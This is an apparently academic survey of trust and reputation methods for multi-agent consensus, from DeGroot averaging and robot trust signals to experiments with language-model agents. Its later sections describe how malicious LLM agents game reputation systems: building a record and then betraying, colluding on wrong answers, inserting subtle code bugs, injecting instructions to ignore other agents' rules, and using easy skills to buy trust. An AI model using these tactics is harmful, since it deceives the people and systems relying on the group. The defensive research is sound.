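Suppose agent A, with an error variance of 1, exchanges estimates with 100 outer agents, each with a variance of 4. The outer agents hear only A and themselves. Every agent weights the estimates it hears by precision, the inverse of the variance of each agent's original report. An agent's influence is then proportional to its own precision multiplied by the total precision of all the agents it hears, including itself. This product is 1 × 26 = 26 for A and 0.25 × 1.25 = 0.3125 for each outer agent, so A has 45% of the total influence.

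| Weights | A's influence | Variance of the final estimate | Shift if A adds 3 to its report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent weights what it hears by precision | 45% | 0.22 | 1.36 |
| Each agent weights what it hears equally | 34% | 0.13 | 1.01 |
| Best weights for all 101 reports together | 4% | 0.04 | 0.12 |

Weighting by precision is less accurate here than equal weighting and less resistant to a false report. Each outer agent's weights would be best for a single exchange with A, but the agents reuse them every round, even though A's estimate soon includes the outer agents' reports as well as its own. Even with equal weights, A has far too much influence because, as Golub and Jackson point out, each agent's influence is then proportional to the number of agents it hears.

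### When a large network finds the truth

Golub and Jackson call a growing network *wise* if all its final estimates converge to the truth as the number of agents increases. They assume that the initial reports are independent and unbiased, and that every agent's error variance is at least some positive minimum. Under these assumptions, they prove that a network is wise if and only if the largest influence of any agent shrinks to zero.

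The variance of the final estimate shows why. It is the sum of all $s_i^2\sigma_i^2$, and it lies between two limits:

$$s_{\max}^2\,\sigma_{\min}^2 \;\le\; V \;\le\; s_{\max}\,\sigma_{\max}^2$$

The lower limit is the least that the most influential agent can contribute. The upper limit holds because the influences sum to one, so their squares sum to at most $s_{\max}$. If one agent always keeps 30% of the influence, at least 9% of its error variance remains in the final estimate, however many others join. If the largest influence goes to zero, the variance of the final estimate also goes to zero.

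A rule that gives top-rated agents a fixed share of the weight therefore prevents a growing network from becoming fully accurate, even if that share is split among a fixed number of experts. Golub and Jackson proved that a network is not wise if a group of limited size receives at least some fixed minimum weight, directly or through others, from everyone outside it. Inverse-variance weights avoid this problem if all agents hear one another and none is vastly more accurate than the rest. A's share is then 4% among 100 less accurate peers and 0.04% among 10,000. In the network where everyone hears only A, A's influence never falls below 44% with inverse-variance weights or 33% with equal weights.

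A low trust weight doesn't guarantee low influence. In another of Golub and Jackson's examples, every follower gives a leader the weight $f$ and keeps the rest for itself, and the leader gives its followers a total weight of $g$. The leader's influence is

$$\frac{f}{f+g}$$

If $f$ and $g$ are both 1%, the leader has half the influence. If the leader gives its followers only 0.1%, it has 91%.

Influence can also build up indirectly. Suppose each agent in a long chain gives 90% of its weight to the agent before it and 10% to the one after it. The first agent, which has no one before it, gives the 90% to itself. Only one other agent listens to it directly, yet it has 89% of the influence. A designer who wants to limit influence has to solve the influence equation for the whole network, because a cap on individual trust weights would miss both cases.

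Golub and Jackson also give two conditions that together make a network wise. Small groups must not receive far more weight than they give to the rest of the network, and they must spread some of their own weight widely. The leader that ignores its followers violates the first condition, and the chain violates the second.

Agents that agree quickly are not necessarily accurate. If everyone copies one agent, they agree after a single round and share that agent's error. Agreement takes hundreds of rounds if each agent keeps 99% of its weight on its own estimate and divides the rest equally among the others, but the result is accurate in a large network.

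In a wise network, a single false report also does little harm, because the final estimate moves by only $s_i$ times the size of the lie. This holds only if the liar averages like everyone else after its first report.

### One agent that never updates

Suppose agent D sends the value 13 in every round and ignores its peers, while each of the others gives D a trust weight of $w$. If the others all start at 10, their next estimate is $13w + 10(1-w)$, and their distance from 13 shrinks from 3 to $3(1-w)$. The same happens in every round, so after $t$ rounds the distance is

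$$3\,(1-w)^t$$

| Weight given to D | Rounds until D has moved the others halfway | Rounds until it has moved them 99% of the way |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 459 |

A low weight delays the outcome but does not change it. Amir, Arieli and colleagues (2021) prove in *Robust Naive Learning in Social Networks* that one such agent, which they call a "bot", eventually brings everyone in any finite connected network to its own value, even agents that don't hear it directly. In the influence equation, D gives all its weight to itself, so it ends up with an influence of 1.

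A robot whose software has frozen would have the same effect without being malicious. A small repeated bias can also shift the common estimate. If an agent with an influence of 0.4 adds 0.01 to its estimate in every round, the common estimate rises by about 0.004 per round, or 4 units after 1,000 rounds.

In a reputation system, therefore, reducing a suspect's weight from 0.1 to 0.01 only delays its influence. To stop that influence, the other agents must cut the weight to zero, stop averaging early, or change the averaging rule. At $w = 0.01$, stopping after ten rounds would limit D to 10% of the distance, but the honest agents might not yet agree with one another.

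### Ignoring small differences

Amir and colleagues propose a change to the rule, which they call *ε-DeGroot*; another name for it is granular DeGroot. An agent first calculates the plain average of its neighbours' estimates. If its own estimate is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of that average, it doesn't move. Otherwise it moves just far enough to be within $\varepsilon$. (In the exact version, it starts from its own estimate of two rounds before, for technical reasons.)

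Suppose honest agents stand in a line, each hearing only the agents next to it, and all start at 10. D stands at one end and always sends 13, and the tolerance is 0.5. The agent next to D hears an average of 11.5 and moves to 11. The next agent hears an average of 10.5, which is within the tolerance, so it stays at 10, and so do all the agents beyond it. Under ordinary DeGroot averaging, the whole line would converge to 13.

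Amir and colleagues prove that this protection holds in any network where each agent has at most a fixed number of neighbours and the number of agents within $r$ steps grows more slowly than $e^{r^\alpha}$ for every positive $\alpha$. For any desired accuracy and probability of success, there is a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a distance $R$ such that every agent more than $R$ steps from the nearest bot achieves both. The result still holds if every agent's observations of its neighbours are off by up to $0.9\varepsilon$.

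A grid of sensors meets the growth condition because the number of sensors within $r$ steps grows roughly as $r^2$, but a network that branches like a tree fails it because that number grows exponentially. The rule also gives no protection where everyone hears the bot, since nobody is then more than one step away. It suits sparse networks spread over an area, though even there it does not protect the agents closest to the bot. It also uses equal weights, so it loses the accuracy that good reputation weights could add.

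### Trust signals from outside the messages

In some networks, agents can learn about a neighbour without relying on the content of its messages. *How Physicality Enables Trust* (Gil, Yemini and colleagues, 2023) surveys such methods for robots, drones and vehicles. For example, a robot can measure the directions from which a radio signal arrives. If the signals from two supposed robots have almost the same directional profile, the two are probably Sybil identities created by one device. Measured distances can also expose an impostor.

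Yemini, Nedić and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems*, built an averaging method on signals of this kind. Each time agent $i$ receives a message from neighbour $j$, it also obtains a *trust observation* $\alpha_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. Values above 1/2 suggest an honest sender and values below 1/2 a malicious one, but any single observation can mislead. The agent adds them up:

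$$\beta_{ij}(t) = \sum_{k=0}^{t}\left(\alpha_{ij}(k) - \tfrac12\right)$$

At each step, an agent trusts the neighbours whose sum is zero or more and ignores the others. All trusted neighbours get the same weight, which is at most $1/\kappa$. For the first $T_0$ rounds, the agents only collect trust observations. They then start averaging while continuing to update the sums.

Let $c$ be the average of $\alpha - 1/2$ for malicious neighbours, which must be negative. After $t+1$ observations, the sum is expected to be $(t+1)c$, so a malicious neighbour keeps its place only if chance has pushed the sum up by at least $(t+1)|c|$. A standard result on sums of independent observations, Hoeffding's inequality, limits the probability of this to

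$$P(\beta_{ij}(t) \ge 0) \le e^{-2(t+1)c^2}$$

The corresponding bound for wrongly excluding an honest neighbour is the same, with its average $d$ in place of $c$.

| Observations | Bound if $c = -0.2$ | Bound if $c = -0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.135 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.0003 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 0.007 |

Because these probabilities fall exponentially, each agent makes only a finite number of classification errors. After the last error, the honest agents give weight only to one another, and their estimates converge. The final value may still be wrong, because false values they mixed in earlier remain in their estimates. This is why the agents wait before they start averaging.

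For $h$ honest and $m$ malicious agents, Yemini and colleagues bound the probability of any misclassification after the waiting period by

$$q = h^2\,\frac{e^{-2T_0d^2}}{1-e^{-2d^2}} + hm\,\frac{e^{-2T_0c^2}}{1-e^{-2c^2}}$$

With 15 agents of each kind, $c = -0.2$ and $d = 0.2$, the bound is above 1 for a wait of 100 rounds, so it guarantees nothing. It falls to 3.6% for 150 rounds and 0.07% for 200. The whole network needs a longer wait than a single pair of agents because there are hundreds of chances for a mistake.

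They also bound the *deviation*, the distance between the final value and the one that the honest agents would have reached alone. If all values lie between $-\eta$ and $\eta$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the deviation is at most

$$\Delta = \frac{2\eta}{\delta}\left(2q + \frac{q_m}{\kappa}\right)$$

where $q_m$ is the second term of $q$. (The theorem as printed has $q$ instead of $2q$, but its proof gives $2q$.) The formula shows that the deviation bound shrinks exponentially with the waiting time, but it adds nothing to the bound on $q$. If $q$ is at most $\delta$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ nobody is misclassified and the deviation is exactly zero. If $q$ is larger than $\delta$, then $\Delta$ exceeds $2\eta$, which is the largest deviation possible in any case.

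The simulations are more informative about what happens after a short wait. Yemini and colleagues used 15 honest agents, up to 30 malicious ones, and weak trust signals with $c = -0.05$ and $d = 0.05$. The malicious agents either sent the most extreme value allowed or stayed close to the honest average and gradually pulled it away. Across 500 runs of each setting, the average deviation was small after a wait of 100 rounds and negligible after 150, even with 30 malicious agents.

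The method did much better than the bounds suggest because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the noisiest possible signals. With the noisiest signals in the simulations, the chance of still trusting a given malicious neighbour after 100 observations is about 0.2%, while the bound is 61%. Yemini and colleagues also derive tighter bounds for signals whose variance is known.

### The connectivity limit

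These results go beyond a classical limit for networks where agents have only one another's messages to go on. In such networks, honest agents can always reach agreement if and only if the number of malicious agents is less than half the network's *connectivity*. Connectivity is the number of separate routes, with no intermediate agents in common, that link any two agents. With five separate routes, for instance, two malicious agents can corrupt at most two of the five copies of a message, leaving a correct majority of three.

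In the simulated network, the classical limit would allow only two malicious agents. Yemini and colleagues' method needs only a chain of links between the honest agents, however many malicious ones surround them. The two results are consistent because agents in the newer method have an extra source of information, the trust signal, which has to be right on average about every neighbour.

### What the trust signal must be like

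A radio signal, like a valid cryptographic key, can help to identify a sender but cannot show that the sender's message is true. As Gil and colleagues put it, "authentication does not equal trustworthiness". An attacker who takes over a real car keeps its radio and position, so a trust signal based only on these would indicate that the car is honest. The average $c$ would then be positive, and every further observation would make the other agents more certain of this wrong conclusion.

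The signal must also be independent of the data that the agents share. If an agent based its trust observations on how close a neighbour's estimate was to its own, a malicious neighbour could gain trust by staying close at first, or by pulling the agent's estimate towards the neighbour's.

Errors in the signal must also be independent over time. Yemini and colleagues acknowledge that the errors may not be independent if the robots and everything around them stand still. If a metal wall distorts one robot's signal in the same way 100 times, the 100 observations contain hardly more information than one.

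Finally, the average must stay steady, which an attacker can prevent by alternating its behaviour. Suppose observations average 0.7 when a neighbour behaves honestly and 0.3 when it attacks. A neighbour that attacks in 40% of rounds averages 0.54, so its sum keeps rising and the others keep trusting it. As with a Beta score that never discounts old observations, an attacker can also behave well for 100 rounds and then attack for about 100 more before the others stop trusting it. If they give it a weight of 0.1, it needs 44 rounds to move their values 99% of the way to its own, and excluding it afterwards doesn't restore their earlier values.

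### Comparing neighbours with the most trusted one

Akgün, Aydın and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks*, address intermittent attackers. At each step, an agent finds the neighbour with the highest sum of trust observations and trusts every neighbour whose sum is within a threshold $\xi_t$ of that highest sum. This replaces the comparison of each sum with zero. One suitable threshold is $\xi_t = \xi\,(t+1)^\gamma$, with $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.

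The threshold has to grow because the sums of two honest neighbours drift apart by chance. This random gap grows roughly as the square root of time, more slowly than the threshold. The gap between an honest neighbour and one that attacks regularly grows in proportion to time and eventually exceeds the threshold. Akgün and colleagues allow attackers to coordinate and to choose when to attack based on their own past attacks. They prove that honest agents still classify all their neighbours correctly from some point on if the attacks are frequent enough.

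Suppose a neighbour attacks in a quarter of rounds, averaging 0.3 in those rounds and 0.7 in the others, as before. Its overall average is 0.6, so agents using the older rule would trust it indefinitely. Under the new rule, it falls behind an honest neighbour by 0.1 per round. With $\xi = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.75$, the bound on the probability that it keeps its place is 1.6% after 5,000 observations and 0.0004% after 10,000. The agents can therefore detect the attacker, but only slowly, and they would have to delay averaging for most of that time to keep its values out.

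An attacker can still escape if it attacks less and less often. If it attacked about $\sqrt{t}$ times in the first $t$ rounds, its expected gap would stay below the threshold forever. The number of attacks would still grow without limit, so the attacker could eventually pull the whole group to its value.

The rule also requires all honest neighbours to have the same average. Suppose an honest robot behind a wall averages 0.65, while the others average 0.7. The older rule would keep it because 0.65 is above 1/2. Under the new rule with the same settings, its gap from the others reaches the threshold after about 10,000 observations, and they then start to exclude it. A designer has to choose between tolerating some occasional attackers and losing some honest agents with poor signals.

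### Confidence instead of a waiting period

Waiting has a cost of its own, since robots that need to agree on a direction may not have 150 rounds to spare. Ballotta and Yemini (2024), in *The Role of Confidence for Trust-based Resilient Consensus (Extended Version)*, let agents start averaging at once but tie them to their own initial reports:

$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_t\,x_i(0) + (1-\lambda_t)\sum_j w_{ij}(t)\,x_j(t)$$

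Each agent again assigns the weights $w_{ij}$ only to neighbours whose trust sum is zero or more. The number $\lambda_t$ starts close to 1, when an agent has little information about its neighbours, and falls towards zero as the agent gains confidence in its classification. Waiting until $T_0$ is the special case in which $\lambda_t$ drops from 1 to 0 all at once.

Earlier work kept $\lambda$ constant, which limits the damage from a bot even if nobody ever detects it. With a constant $\lambda$ of 0.1, honest agents that all start at 10 and give a weight of 0.01 to a bot at 13 end up only 8% of the way to the bot's value. But a constant $\lambda$ also prevents honest agents with different initial reports from ever fully agreeing, because each remains partly tied to its own report. Letting $\lambda_t$ fade restores agreement, but relies on the trust sums having removed the malicious agents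 by then.

Ballotta and Yemini analyse a weight that fades exponentially, $\lambda_t = \lambda_0 e^{-\gamma t}$. With $\lambda_0 = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, the weight on an agent's initial report falls from 0.9 to 0.45 after 14 rounds and 0.07 after 50. Misclassified neighbours distort the result if the weight fades too quickly, and the agents take a long time to agree if it fades very slowly. Ballotta and Yemini conclude that the weight should fade at a rate that matches the average time agents need to classify their neighbours correctly. The agents therefore need some idea in advance of how informative their trust signals are.

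*Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis with tighter bounds on the deviation and results on convergence speed, and tests the method in simulated platoons of vehicles with fake members. It describes a trade-off between speed and accuracy that the designer has to settle for each task. A fast, slightly distorted agreement may suit a platoon that must brake together, while robots mapping a building can wait for a more accurate one.

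They also state that no robot can manipulate the trust signal attached to its own transmissions. Their robots still compare each trust sum with zero, so an agent that attacks in 40% of rounds would remain trusted here too. Once the influence of the initial reports had faded, the agent could pull the others to its value just as it could under plain averaging.

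## How misreporting agents exploit reputation: experiments with language-model agents

Language-model agents usually have to judge one another by their answers and past records alone, whereas robots can check a neighbour's messages against its radio signal. A dishonest agent chooses its answers, so it shapes its own record. Recent experiments measure how much harm such agents can do and how much reputation weights limit it.

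### What the attacks exploit

*A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, 2009) divides attacks into five classes. Attackers can inflate their own scores (*self-promotion*), lower other agents' scores (*slandering*) or escape a bad record (*whitewashing*). They can also work as a team that combines such methods (*orchestrated* attacks) or stop the system from calculating scores (*denial of service*).

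For MiniRep, Zhang and colleagues adapted two of these classes, self-promotion and orchestrated attacks, to language models that debate a question. They added small errors like those software engineers insert into programs to check whether their tests catch them. Other studies look at agents that earn a reputation for one skill and use it when doing tasks that need another. The table groups these attacks by what they exploit.

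| What the attacker exploits | What it does | Why its reputation does not stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A good record | Answers honestly for a while, then attacks | The score reflects past answers |
| Agreement within one task | Supports the same wrong answer as its accomplices | Agreement looks like independent confirmation |
| Plausibility | Changes one detail of a correct answer | The error looks like an honest mistake |
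| Credit from another skill | Does well on easy tasks to be chosen for different ones | The score mixes evidence about different abilities |

Hoffman and colleagues use the term *traitor* for an agent that builds a good record and then attacks. Traitors can also work in teams to carry out an *oscillation attack*, in which one team misbehaves while another behaves well and props up its partners' reputations. The teams swap roles when the first team's scores get too low.

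An agent can also exploit a good reputation without wanting to do harm. In federated learning, participants train a shared model without revealing their data. *A Reputation-Aware Defense Framework for Strategic Behaviors in Federated Learning* (2025) describes "cold-start deception", in which a participant trains honestly at first, then puts in less effort to save computation while its reputation is still high.

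*DART* (2026) tests a reputation system for teams of language-model agents in a 150-round simulation, where three malicious agents built up trust and then attacked. The team's success rate fell to 87.6% between rounds 30 and 64, and recovered to 99.8% after the system had isolated all three. One attacker's reputation fell from 0.50 to 0.06 within two rounds. The other two mixed attacks with honest work, and their reputations fell more slowly.

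A system can catch traitors sooner by giving recent bad behaviour extra weight, as MATE does, but Hoffman and colleagues warn that the extra weight also makes slander more effective. If false accusations can enter the record, attackers can use them to shut out an honest agent.

Coordinated attackers can all submit the same wrong answer, or search for the wrong answer likely to affect the result most. They can also support one wrong conclusion with different arguments, which is harder to detect by looking for copies.

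Small errors can pass a quick check. In one of Zhang and colleagues' programming examples, a program should find numbers that are closer together than a threshold. A faulty version also accepts numbers exactly the threshold apart. It gives the right output on the sample input and fails only in that rare case.

### How MiniRep combines records with current answers

A debate between language models has three phases. The agents propose answers, discuss them for one or more rounds, and combine them into one. MiniRep changes only the last phase.

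Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about the centre of a circle. Seven honest agents give the correct answer, (3, −1), and three malicious agents with excellent records answer (3, 1). If weights depend only on past performance, the three can outweigh the seven. Under the log-odds rule, for example, three agents that have been right 90% of the time have a total weight of 6.6, while seven that have been right 65% of the time have 4.3.

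MiniRep therefore checks the current answers before it combines them. Its first module, the *Response Analyzer*, scores the quality of each answer. Three quarters of the score normally comes from a small checking model, the *verifier*, and the rest from agreement with the other answers. A second, much smaller network looks for signs of manipulation, such as text that tells the other agents to ignore their instructions or falsely claims that everyone agrees. The module can block an answer for the current task if the evidence against it is strong.

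The *Reputation-Aware Aggregator* then adjusts each agent's historical weight by multiplying it by

$$e^{\,3(q-q_{\text{med}})\,-\,8r}$$

where $q$ is the quality of the agent's answer, $q_{\text{med}}$ the median quality of all the answers and $r$ a risk value between 0 and 1. An agent whose answer is 0.2 below the median keeps 55% of its weight if there is no sign of risk. A blocked answer has a risk of at least 0.9, and the module also multiplies its weight by 0.01. If its quality equals the median, its weight falls by a factor of more than 100,000, so even an excellent record cannot rescue it.

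The aggregator also limits the combined weight of agents that run on the same underlying model, since they are likely to make the same mistakes. If the largest weight among $m$ such agents is $p$, their total cannot exceed

$$p\,\bigl[1 + 0.15(\sqrt{m}-1)\bigr]$$

Three equally weighted agents together get at most 1.11 times the weight of one, and a hundred get at most 2.35 times. This prevents an attacker from gaining much by running many copies of one model, provided the registry correctly records which model each agent uses.

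After the group settles on its answer, the *State Updater* revises the records. An agent's recent quality score moves 30% of the way towards a worse result but only 8% of the way towards a better one. An agent whose answer was blocked also carries a penalty into the next tasks, and this penalty fades after a run of good answers.

### MiniRep and older systems under attack

Zhang and colleagues tested groups of ten agents, three of them malicious. MiniRep selected seven agents for each task and combined their answers. The experiments used 100 tasks from each of three datasets: MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval Pro (Python programming) and GoEmotions (labelling the emotions in short texts). Four mixes of strong and weak models, four choices of malicious agents and seven attacks made 112 attack conditions per dataset.

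All the methods used the same stored answers, and the agents did not debate, so the results show how well each method weighs answers but not what happens when a malicious agent persuades honest ones to change their answers.

The table compares the average percentage of correct answers under MiniRep, a plain majority vote and three older reputation systems. The third older system, TrueSkill, is a rating method from online games that ranks the agents after each task.

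| Method | MATH, no attack | MATH, attacked | HumanEval Pro, no attack | HumanEval Pro, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain majority | 59.25 | 43.75 | 79.50 | 51.75 |
| Beta | 55.25 | 54.37 | 76.75 | 73.87 |
| EigenTrust | 56.00 | 42.01 | 76.50 | 77.92 |
| TrueSkill | 51.75 | 48.56 | 77.50 | 71.01 |
| MiniRep | 66.75 | 61.95 | 77.75 | 78.15 |

Without an attack, a plain majority vote beat all three older reputation systems (Beta, TrueSkill and EigenTrust) on both MATH and HumanEval Pro. Simple averages often beat elaborate weights in economic forecasting too. Under attack, Beta beat the majority vote by about 11 points on MATH and 22 on HumanEval Pro. TrueSkill also beat the majority vote on both datasets, but EigenTrust did slightly worse than the majority vote on MATH.

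EigenTrust's result on MATH is probably poor evidence of how well it works in its original use. The agents in these tests do not rate one another, so Zhang and colleagues used the verifier's scores as every agent's ratings, which left EigenTrust's repeated averaging no differences between raters to use. EigenTrust also replaces negative totals with zero, so it weights all agents equally when every agent's total is negative. On MATH, the verifier gave low scores to almost half of the answers that contained no attack, and EigenTrust let at least one attack answer into its group of seven in 94.8% of attacked tasks, almost the same as choosing seven agents at random (95.2%). On HumanEval Pro, the verifier gave low scores to only about 6% of the answers that contained no attack, and EigenTrust was the best of the older systems under attack.

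TrueSkill's results illustrate the danger of relying on the best agents. In one set of programming tests, three agents behaved honestly for 30 tasks and then attacked in all the others. TrueSkill scored 79% when the attackers ran on weaker models and 51% when they ran on the strongest ones, while Beta scored 80% and 75% respectively. TrueSkill's score probably dropped more because its weights rise exponentially with an agent's rating, while Beta's are proportional to the agent's score.

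MiniRep had the highest score in 84 of the 112 MATH conditions, including all 28 with seven strong and three weak models. The conditions reuse the same 100 questions, so the 84 results are not independent. MiniRep led Beta by 11.5 points without an attack and by 7.6 points with one. The attacks therefore reduced MiniRep's accuracy more than Beta's, so its lead does not come mainly from resisting them.

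On MATH, at least one attack answer got into MiniRep's selected group in 51% of attacked tasks, compared with 31% for Beta. When that happened, the final answer matched an attack answer 26% of the time with MiniRep and 41% with Beta. Multiplying these averages suggests that attackers determined the final answer in roughly 13% of attacked tasks under either system, so MiniRep's advantage on MATH seems to come mostly from choosing better among the honest answers.

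The verifier probably explains much of this. The older systems received the same verifier's scores only after each decision, whereas MiniRep used them to make the decision. Zhang and colleagues did not test MiniRep without the verifier, so it is not clear how much MiniRep's reputation records add.

MiniRep did not score highest in every test. On HumanEval Pro, it was 1.75 points behind plain majority voting without an attack, and it led EigenTrust by only 0.23 points under attack. On GoEmotions, it had the highest rate of exactly correct labels, but on a measure that gives partial credit it scored 33.94% under attack, against 34.87% for Beta. When all the agents ran on weaker models, Beta also scored slightly higher on MATH, with 36.04% against 35.71%.

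### When most of the agents are dishonest

If most agents are dishonest, agreement points to the wrong answer, so the group needs another source of evidence. Ebrahimi and colleagues use the outside judge model described earlier, whose grades change each agent's credibility score in proportion to that agent's contribution.

One measure of an agent's contribution is the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint reward. It is the average change in the grade when the agent's answer is added to each subgroup it could join. Calculating it requires grading every possible subgroup, and the number of subgroups doubles with each extra agent. The method also doesn't work when agents talk to each other, because removing one agent could change what the others say. In those cases, the judge instead reads the discussion and estimates each agent's contribution. The agents never see these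 estimates, which makes the estimates harder to manipulate.

Reputation scores then help only if the judge can tell who misled whom. Suppose an honest and a dishonest agent each contribute a fifth of every wrong answer. With a learning rate of 0.2, each loses 4% of its score per wrong answer, so both scores halve after 17 wrong answers and their relative weights never change. In one logged example, the group chose a wrong answer although one agent's latest answer was correct. That agent's score still fell from 0.4711 to 0.4688, because the judge held it responsible for the largest share of the result.

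In the main tests, three of the five agents were dishonest, and scores generally helped a coordinating model that would otherwise have treated all the agents equally. For example, the scores raised accuracy on school mathematics from 23% to 43% when the agents were built on the small model Llama 3.2 3B and arranged in a chain.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also varied the number of dishonest agents from one to four. On multiple-choice questions in mathematics and statistics, accuracy with the scores stayed within two percentage points of 31%, while the simpler methods never exceeded 24%. Accuracy with the scores was stable but low, since guessing among four options would give 25%.

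On the school mathematics problems, a plain majority vote did better than the credibility scores, even though most of the agents were dishonest. Some of the dishonest agents switched to the correct answer during the discussion. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that these agents were persuaded by honest ones or were hiding their intentions. Attackers that can be persuaded to stop are easier to resist than committed ones, so these tests may overstate how well the system would cope with real attackers.

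The results also depended heavily on the judge. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with the weaker Llama 3.2 3B as judge, the accuracy of their best group on school mathematics fell by 54%. On programming tasks, even GPT-4o mini often approved faulty code, although it had a reference solution and tests. Accuracy with the scores was 16% or less, compared with 32% for a single agent before any discussion.

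The system also depends on the coordinator, the model that sees the scores and writes the final answer, because a compromised coordinator could ignore the scores. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that a judge good enough to guide the group might do better by answering the questions itself. A group could avoid this problem by scoring agents on questions with known answers and then using those scores on new questions, but a traitor could answer the first set honestly.

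### Separate scores for separate skills

A single score can also mislead when all the agents are honest but good at different things. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, describe two agents competing for a security audit. One has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate. The other has completed only 50 debugging tasks but also 30 security audits, with an 85% success rate confirmed by experts. A single score would probably favour the first agent. Chishti and colleagues propose keeping separate records for each type of work and giving more weight to results that have passed a stricter check, but they have not tested this design.

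Separate records leave little evidence for each skill. An agent may have hundreds of completed tasks in total but only two of the kind that matters. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, therefore let one skill borrow evidence from another. Their estimate of an agent's ability at skill $k$ is

$$\hat\tau_k = \frac{\sum_{j} W_{kj}\,n_j\,o_j}{\sum_{j} W_{kj}\,n_j}$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of tasks the agent has done with skill $j$, and $o_j$ is its average score on them. The *coupling* $W_{kj}$ determines how much evidence about skill $j$ counts towards skill $k$, and $W_{kk}$ is always 1.

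Suppose an agent has succeeded at one of two phone tasks and at all 20 of its note-taking tasks. Its estimated ability at phone tasks depends on the coupling between the two skills:

| Method | Coupling | Estimated ability at phone tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 0 | 0.50 |
| Fixed borrowing | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| Borrowing in proportion to the correlation between skills (here 0.86) | 0.086 | 0.73 |
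| One overall score | 1 | 0.95 |

Xia and Wang measured *routing regret*, the gap in true ability between the best available agent and the one a system chooses. (In online learning, regret instead compares a method's losses with those of the best fixed choice.) In simulations with 12 agents and four skills, borrowing evidence between skills helped most when the agents differed greatly, the skills were correlated and evidence was scarce. With one observation per skill, it reduced regret from 0.176 to 0.107. Separate scores for each skill did equally well when evidence was plentiful, and one overall score was enough when the agents were similar. Borrowing between unrelated skills did harm if the coupling was fixed, but not if it depended on the measured correlation.

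AppWorld is a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps, such as those for messages, payments and music. In published results for 14 agents on 168 tasks, always using the best overall agent gave an average score of 0.743, and choosing the best agent for each app gave 0.784.

Some of this small gain may be luck, because Xia and Wang used the same runs to choose the best agents and to measure their advantage. The gain was largest, at 0.06 to 0.09, when they split the tasks by difficulty, which left about ten runs for each agent and app. It was only 0.01 on a harder set with about 48 runs for each. They attribute this pattern to differences in how strongly the skills were correlated, but having fewer runs would also make chance differences between agents larger.

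### How an easy skill can buy trust in another

Borrowing gives an attacker a way to turn easy successes into trust elsewhere. Xia and Wang added an agent to the AppWorld data that had a perfect record in note-taking and had never attempted a phone task. Suppose it has completed $B$ note-taking tasks and the coupling is $\beta$. Its estimated ability at phone tasks is

$$\hat\tau_{\text{phone}} = \frac{\beta \cdot B \cdot 1}{\beta \cdot B} = 1$$

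$\beta$ and $B$ cancel out, so a single success at note-taking gives the agent a perfect score for phone tasks, however weak the coupling. An honest agent with 23 successes in 24 phone tasks would score less than 1 and lose the work to the agent that had only taken notes. In the experiment, routing regret rose from 0 to 0.94, almost the maximum of 1, because the system sent phone tasks to an agent that could not do them.

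The attack also made separate scores look worse than a single overall score. Their measured advantage fell from +0.19 to −0.06 because the attacker's perfect record made it appear to be the best agent overall. A designer who returned to a single score for this reason would make things worse, since the attacker would then rank first for every task.

Several obvious defences failed. Limiting the number of note-taking tasks did not help because one task is enough for the attack, and capping borrowed evidence had no effect. Basing the coupling on the correlation between skills failed because note-taking and phone skills are correlated among honest agents. A detector identified every attacker without false alarms, but detection reduces the harm only if the system acts on the warning.

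Splitting the note-taking record among up to six Sybil identities didn't weaken the attack. But the attack failed when the attacker had also failed at real phone tasks, because those failures counted at full weight and its note-taking successes at only a tenth.

### Requiring some direct evidence

The defence that worked, which Xia and Wang call a *zero-evidence gate*, stops borrowing for any agent with no evidence on the target skill. It reduced the regret caused by the attack from 0.94 to zero and left the estimates of agents that had attempted phone tasks unchanged.

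But the gate only checks whether evidence exists, not whether it is good. An attacker can attempt one phone task, fail, and become eligible to borrow again. With $m$ failures at phone tasks and $B$ successes at note-taking, its estimate is

$$\frac{\beta B}{\beta B + m}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and one failure, one note-taking success gives only 0.09, while 64 give 0.86. In Xia and Wang's tests, 64 were enough for the attacker to start receiving phone tasks again. With the gate, the attack therefore requires 64 easy tasks and a failure instead of one easy task.

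The attacker did not succeed within 64 note-taking tasks when it had two or more failures. This offers limited reassurance, because an attacker needs only one failure to pass the gate. The formula also depends only on the ratio of $B$ to $m$, so an attacker with two failures would succeed after at most 128 note-taking tasks.

A stricter gate that required five attempts would take about five times as much effort to pass, but it would also shut out more honest newcomers. Borrowing is meant to help agents with little direct evidence, but the gate denies it to those with none.

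A milder alternative is to start every record with one good and one bad result, as the Beta score does. At $\beta = 0.1$, the attacker's estimate for phone tasks would then be

$$\frac{0.1B+1}{0.1B+2}$$

This is 0.52 after one note-taking success, 0.77 after 24 and 0.88 after 64. The attack would again require dozens of tasks, and honest newcomers would still get some credit for related experience. Neither method removes the incentive to build up credit on easy tasks.

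### Attackers that study the defence

Most attackers in these experiments follow a script. Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing one that responds to the defence, with an adaptive attack in which the current state of MiniRep's records determines which malicious agents attack. They did not test attackers that know how the verifier works and write answers to fool it. Because MiniRep uses the verifier's score both to weight the current answer and to update the agent's record, an answer that fooled the verifier would gain influence immediately and improve the attacker's reputation for the next task.

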